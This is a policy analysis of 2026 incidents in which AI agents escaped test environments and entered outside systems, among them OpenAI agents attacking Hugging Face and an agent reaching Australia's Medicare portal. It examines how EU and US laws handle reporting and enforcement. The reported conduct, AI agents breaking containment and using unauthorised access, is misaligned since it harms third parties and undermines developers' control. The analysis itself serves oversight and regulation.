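In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it.

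On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three versions of Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 tests, according to Știrile ProTV's Romanian report *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*. The faulty tests went back to April. Anthropic said the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, and that Claude had not tried to escape.

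The difference affects how a developer should respond. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier, so the company needed stronger containment and better monitoring. According to Anthropic's account, a barrier was missing, which is easier to correct. But the result was much the same for the organisations whose systems the models entered.

Other developers have had similar problems. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, also mentioned Meta and independent evaluators when she spoke about incidents in October, according to the Italian news site Punto Informatico.

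None of these incidents depended on a public release, and a model that is never released may never have a transparency report.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express). Officials said they might still follow up more formally, which suggests that the briefings were not full incident reports. The Commission could not yet investigate or fine either company because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

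### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market or an AI system into service. Lawyers cited in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) argue that this exemption puts tests beyond the AI Office's reach. The question became urgent in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies.

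The Commission disagrees with the lawyers. One of its officials told reporters that it will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, citing the Hugging Face incident as an example. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, described the Act's reach more broadly in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying the Commission can enforce it "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the internal market.

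Four members of the European Parliament read the law more narrowly. In September, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, they said that the Act does not apply to research, development or testing, and that this exposes Europeans to dangerous experiments. One of them, Brando Benifei, was a lead negotiator of the Act and would presumably prefer it to have a wide reach. Their view doesn't bind a court, but it is awkward for the Commission that one of the law's negotiators sees a gap in it.

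The Commission's best argument is that lawmakers meant the exemption to leave researchers free to experiment, and an experiment that breaks into another company's systems is no longer a private matter. A weaker argument is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", since the escape reached Hugging Face's actual systems. The Act defines such testing as a planned, temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accidental escape well.

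The wording of the main exemption, Article 2(8), also supports the lawyers' position. The exemption ends when a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service, both of which are deliberate acts. It does not mention a model's effects. A developer whose agent breaks out of a test has not supplied that agent to anyone.

Kwon and Casper offer another way to bring internal models under the Act. "Putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for the developer's own use. Under the Act's recitals, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, a model that staff use every day to write code could be covered before any customer sees it, and the research exemption would no longer apply.

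This argument is stronger for everyday internal use than for the July tests, since a developer still testing a model has not necessarily started using it. It also holds only if the use falls outside an exception in the same recital for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Writing the code for the next commercial model might well be essential, but taking part in a hacking test probably isn't.

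The answer may therefore depend on which model was involved. The Commission has a good case if the developer was testing a model it had already released in the EU, because the exemption had ended, but a much weaker one if the model had never been released. One of Anthropic's three models, Mythos 5, was available to a limited number of partners by the time of the announcement. That does not prove it was on the EU market, especially as the US government had heavily restricted access to Mythos outside the United States.

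Both companies have signed the Code, which covers a model's whole lifecycle and requires signatories to report serious incidents. But the Code is a means of complying with the Act, so it cannot extend the Act to a model that the Act excludes. The Court of Justice may have to decide the question. Lawmakers could settle it more quickly and clearly by amending Article 2(8) so that the duty to report serious incidents begins when training does. This would not affect ordinary research, but a developer would have to report an experiment that harmed someone else.

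### Definitions and deadlines

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets specific deadlines for these reports, depending on the type of harm. The American laws use a narrower category, the "critical safety incident", and set shorter deadlines when lives are in immediate danger.

| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline for the first report |
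|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident: death or injury caused by tampering with or stealing the weights, or by loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to produce this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days |
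| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Critical safety incident, defined in much the same way | 72 hours |
| New York | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

Reports under the Code go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Reports under California's law go to the Office of Emergency Services, and those under New York's go to DIGIT. The 24-hour warnings go to whichever authority is best placed to act, such as the police. Both states require every frontier developer to report, whatever its revenue.

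If the AI Act applied, the Hugging Face incident would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, and OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it. In California, it would probably not qualify as a critical safety incident unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the last part of the definition describes. Nobody died, and the law's threshold for catastrophic damage is $1 billion, so a developer could lose control of hundreds of agents without having to file an incident report with the state.

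A narrow definition is useful because the few officials who read the reports could easily miss the serious incidents if developers had to report every case in which an agent broke a rule. But unauthorised access to another organisation's systems is rare and serious enough that it should have its own entry on the list, whether or not anyone is hurt.

When each of these deadlines starts depends on what the developer knows. Under the Code, the clock starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and in California it starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer in New York therefore cannot wait to finish its investigation before reporting, but it can amend its report later.

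A reporting deadline that starts with discovery gives a developer time to establish the facts, but puts no pressure on it to look for incidents. The Code suggests that signatories look for incidents in media reports, research and user complaints, which work well as sources for a public product but poorly for an internal model. Regulators should ask for the date of the incident as well as the date of discovery, because a long gap between them would be a sign that the developer's monitoring had failed.

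### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The EU, California and New York rules did not govern that notification. They require reports to their own authorities, and their ordinary incident rules do not require a developer to tell a foreign government that an agent has entered that government's systems.

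The case is still useful for testing the deadlines, so the table below applies each one as if the incident had qualified and the report had gone to the right authority.

| Deadline | Latest due date if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Latest due date if it learned on 31 August | Would 10 September have been in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach: 5 days | 6 August | 5 September | No |
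| EU Code, breach of fundamental rights: 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | Only if OpenAI learned on or after 26 August |
| California: 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | Only if OpenAI learned on or after 26 August |
| New York: 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | No |

The incident probably would not have qualified in California, for the same reasons as the Hugging Face attack. New York's law was not yet in force. In the EU, even the Commission's broad reading requires an effect on the EU market, and access to an Australian portal would not normally have one.

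Faster reporting would have solved only part of the problem. At least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the access, and no deadline in the table would have shortened that period, though better monitoring might have. The simplest way to shorten the remaining time would be a duty to tell the affected organisation promptly, wherever it is. That organisation is usually best placed to limit the damage, and it may have its own legal duties to the people whose data it holds.

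### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a risky internal use long before it appears in a quarterly summary or causes an incident. They can also tell a regulator which documents to request, making it easier to investigate a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report that a developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The second ground matters because a dangerous internal use may be legal. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

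These protections apply only to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer who happened to notice an agent using somebody else's login might not. California's general employment law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected breach of law. It would not necessarily protect them for warning about an experiment that was reckless but lawful.

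New York's act contains no equivalent protection, as Kwon and Casper point out. Illinois will have one from 1 January 2027. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, and the AI Office has a confidential channel for them. But most frontier models are built in the United States, and a researcher in San Francisco could find it hard to use European employment protections against an American employer. Employees also can't be sure that a dangerous test breaches the AI Act, because the research exemption is disputed.

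Even with good legal protection, an employee has to recognise the problem, know that it matters to a regulator and accept a risk to their career. Regulators could make the decision to report easier by publishing examples of internal uses they want reported, such as an agent that can change its own monitoring or one that has reached systems outside the company. The protection should cover anyone who works with frontier models, including contractors, since the first person to see an agent misbehave may not work in a safety role.

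## Enforcement and differences between jurisdictions

In the EU, the Commission can demand documents, inspect a model, require safeguards, keep the model off the market and fine its provider. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on penalties, which are far smaller than the EU's fines. But by early December 2026, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of its formal powers, while California's attorney general had already taken OpenAI to court.

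### The EU's powers

The AI Office starts informally. It has held technical compliance dialogues with providers since August 2025, and the European Commission describes these talks as its first choice for assessing compliance. If they are not enough, it has five formal powers:

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it means for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | To assess compliance, or to help the scientific panel do its work | It must supply documents and answers by a deadline |
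| Model evaluation | The information is insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigation | It must give officials or their experts access to the model |
| Required measures | The provider is not complying, or an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk | It must correct the failure or add safeguards |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Where necessary and appropriate | It must limit the model's availability or take it off the EU market |
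| Fine | The provider has broken the rules intentionally or negligently | It pays up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A request for information can cover the records that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else the European Commission needs to assess compliance. *Article 91* requires each request to state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect or incomplete answers. A provider can let its lawyers reply, but remains responsible for what they write.

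Accounts differ on whether the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring its first request. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) and a legal note on Mondaq both treat silence as grounds for a fine. But according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for not replying. The title of the first requests, "Simple request for information", fits Euractiv's account, because in EU competition law the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a formal decision but not for ignoring a simple request. Article 91 makes no such distinction and states that providers "shall" supply the information, so a provider that stayed silent would be taking a considerable risk.

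The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. The scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by formally warning the Office of a systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to require access that includes the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. METR's voluntary agreement with Anthropic, by comparison, excludes the model's architecture. The Commission can also make the provider switch off its logging, which should stop the provider from studying the tests. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes.

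The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR and Apollo Research, but the regulation does not automatically exclude experts with such contracts.

If an evaluation reveals a serious problem, the provider can offer to correct it, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. Taking a model off the market works well when customers reach it through the developer's servers, but does little about open weights that people have already downloaded.

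### Stopping a release in an emergency

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, the Commission must find that the provider appears, on an initial assessment, to have broken the AI Act, and that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

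Suppose that, a week before the release of Heron-2, an employee uses the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report that the developer skipped its cybersecurity tests. The Commission could conclude that the developer had probably breached its duty to evaluate the model, and order it to postpone the launch while officials investigated. Without the employee's tip, the Office might learn of the problem too late to delay the launch, since the developer can submit its Model Report on the day of release.

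The Commission's power to block a release by interim order is close to a veto, but its legal basis is open to challenge. The power comes from an implementing regulation, which can only fill in the details of the law it implements. This regulation relies on two provisions of the AI Act, on the arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines. A provider could argue that neither allows the Commission to create a new power to block a release. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it have a model withdrawn, and that an interim order only does so sooner. Putting the power in the Act itself would be safer, because a provider is most likely to challenge it in court when a launch is days away.

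### How large the penalties are

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the EU's limit, which amounts to:

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies instead and can be a much larger share of turnover. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, it would be 15%.

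California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois can also fine large developers. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in about €1 million every 26 minutes and €600 million every 11 days.

If a large developer published a transparency report without any of the four required risk summaries, a California court might count one violation or four. Even four would cost the developer at most $4 million, which could be less than it would lose by delaying a launch for a day. The state penalties therefore work mainly through bad publicity and an official finding that the company broke the law.

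Most breaches should lead to fines below the EU's maximum, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. A late training summary, for example, should not lead to a fine of €600 million. For the largest companies, losing access to the EU market may be a more serious threat than a fine. If the company with a turnover of €20 billion earned a fifth of it from the model's EU customers, withdrawing the model for three months would cost it about €1 billion in sales.

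The Commission must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the Commission's file, but its own employees see only the documents cited in the findings, with other people's secrets removed. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

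### The Commission's first requests

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose AI models begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| By 14 October | OpenAI and Anthropic have received requests |
| 6 November | Both companies receive further questions about their incidents |
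| 24 November | The Commission receives their replies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings are planned |

Sources disagree about the date of the first requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. The Mondaq note gives 29 August, but Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post that the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen published that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

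In its August requests, the Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

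The other requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The Commission chose companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. This was a sensible place to start because anyone can check whether a summary exists, while a poor risk assessment is much harder to detect and prove.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the requests covered, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The panel had met to discuss loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself, according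 to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

Virkkunen disclosed another round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic during a visit to Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), published on Monday 9 November, quotes her as saying that specific questions about the incidents had gone to both companies the previous Friday. Bloomberg dates the Commission's questions to October. Both dates can be right, because KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that each company received two requests.

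In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. According to Uuk, it also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She believes developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A request for information can't solve that problem, because a company can only hand over what it has recorded.

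### What formal proceedings could involve

Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or in January if the decision was delayed. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December, it had not announced any proceedings or fines.

The sources also described a possible way around the AI Act's research exemption. The Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research, so the alleged breach would be the poor risk assessment rather than the test. This argument is more promising than claiming that a test becomes a release when an agent escapes, because Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development. But the companies could reply that the duty does not apply to models that were never on the EU market.

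OpenAI could also argue that a fine for the attack on Hugging Face would be retrospective, because the attack took place in July and the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. The Commission could answer that the duties had already applied for almost a year. It could also rely on failures that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that still did not consider whether agents might escape.

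President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that the cases could increase tensions with the United States. This political risk gives the Commission a reason to choose a case with strong evidence and a clear effect in Europe, but it is a poor reason not to enforce the law, because European providers have the same duties.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 employees worked on AI safety. A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The 60 members of the scientific panel can help with technical questions, but most have other jobs.

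An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, calls on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, market removal and fines if necessary. Its signatories, who include Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also want the EU to be able to check what providers tell it, for example about computing use and test results. This ability would probably do more good than a quick fine, because a provider that expects nobody to check its answers has less reason to look hard for problems.

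Outsiders can help find breaches, but the official channels serve some of them better than others. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. A photographer who cannot find a model's training summary does not clearly fit any of the three. She can still write to the Office, but a channel for rights holders would give the Office better evidence about copyright.

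### Enforcement in the American states

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives developers' confidential reports, and the attorney general decides whether to seek a penalty. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports that leaves out company names, so the public will see how often developers report incidents.

The best-known complaint under SB 53 is the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had promised. Only the attorney general can sue under the law. Still, the complaint shows an advantage of public reporting, since no outside group could have checked OpenAI's promises against a confidential Model Report.

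The attorney general's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is more serious for OpenAI than the Midas complaint. SB 53's incident-reporting duty would be a weak basis for such a case because the attack probably did not meet the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The law would better support a claim that OpenAI had not followed its own framework or had misled the public about its risks.

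States can also use their general laws against frontier developers. Florida has no law like SB 53, yet its attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks. If the court agreed, it would impose a restriction found in none of the three frontier laws. Courts are a slow and unpredictable way to make safety policy, since a judge must decide a particular dispute on the evidence the two sides present. But a court order can cost a developer much more than a $1 million fine.

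New York's DIGIT office is closer to a specialised regulator. Large frontier developers must register with it by 1 January 2027, and it can clarify uncertain terms by making rules, without waiting for a lawsuit. It cannot order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. Its influence will depend on whether it can hire people who understand the reports it receives.

Illinois will rely more on private auditors, who from 2028 should discover some breaches that a company would never admit in a public report. Finding the same breach two years in a row will achieve little unless the state is willing to act on it.

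### The dispute over a federal law

Congress could replace these state laws with a national one, and the main dispute is over how far a national law should override them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply with SB 53.

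Supporters of a single federal law argue that frontier models are national products. A developer cannot practically train one version for Illinois and another for New York, so the strictest state can set the rules for everyone. Preventing biological attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure is also largely a federal responsibility, and federal agencies hold classified information that state officials lack.

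Opponents reply that the only American laws written specifically for frontier releases are currently state laws. If Congress overrode these laws before agreeing on a replacement, developers would be subject only to general laws and their own promises. States can also try different approaches, and Illinois's audits and New York's specialised office may work better than anything Congress would have chosen in advance.

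The scope of a federal override of state law matters more than whether there is one. Suppose a federal law required transparency reports but did not mention audits. If it overrode all state laws on frontier models, Illinois's audit requirement would end without a replacement. If it overrode only state rules on transparency reports, the audit requirement would remain. Congress could also set a national minimum and let states go further, although developers would then still face different requirements in different states.

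The argument for uniformity was stronger when states seemed likely to pass very different laws. The three existing laws are so similar that most of the extra work comes from their different incident deadlines and audit rules. Congress could standardise the deadlines without removing the other duties. SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a suitable federal incident-reporting standard.

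The White House Accord of September 2026 has no penalties, so it is not an adequate substitute for binding law. The signatories' later promise to hire outside auditors by the end of the year is at least easy to check. In January, outsiders can ask each company who its auditor is, what that auditor may inspect and who will see the results. A company that falsely claimed to have kept the promise might face action under general laws against misleading business practices.

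Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that voters' concerns about AI and data centres contributed to the result. The new majorities probably make it harder to pass a federal law that only removes state rules, but President Trump can still veto a strict one.

### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

The UK has no law on the release of frontier models, but its AI Security Institute can publish quickly. Wright reports that on 4 August the institute disclosed unauthorised actions by AI agents, a week after the tests in which they occurred. It attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The British approach works as long as developers want the institute's help. The European Commission has stronger powers but has published much less about the incidents it is examining.

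China can control a launch more directly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if their public-facing services could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies need official clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public. The review has focused heavily on political and other prohibited content, and a developer can pass it without publishing any tests for biological or cyber risks. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do little to control a company that publishes a model's weights for people elsewhere.

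South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models, defined in part by the same threshold of 10^26 operations that the American states use, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. This fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the law depends on companies' willingness to obey the ministry.

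Incidents cross these borders more easily than investigations do. An American developer's agents can enter a system in Europe or Australia before anyone there knows that the model exists. According to Uuk, Virkkunen has said that the EU is therefore seeking common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The signatories of the open letter support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. An agreement just to share incident reports would be easier to reach, because governments could warn one another about a model while keeping their own laws.
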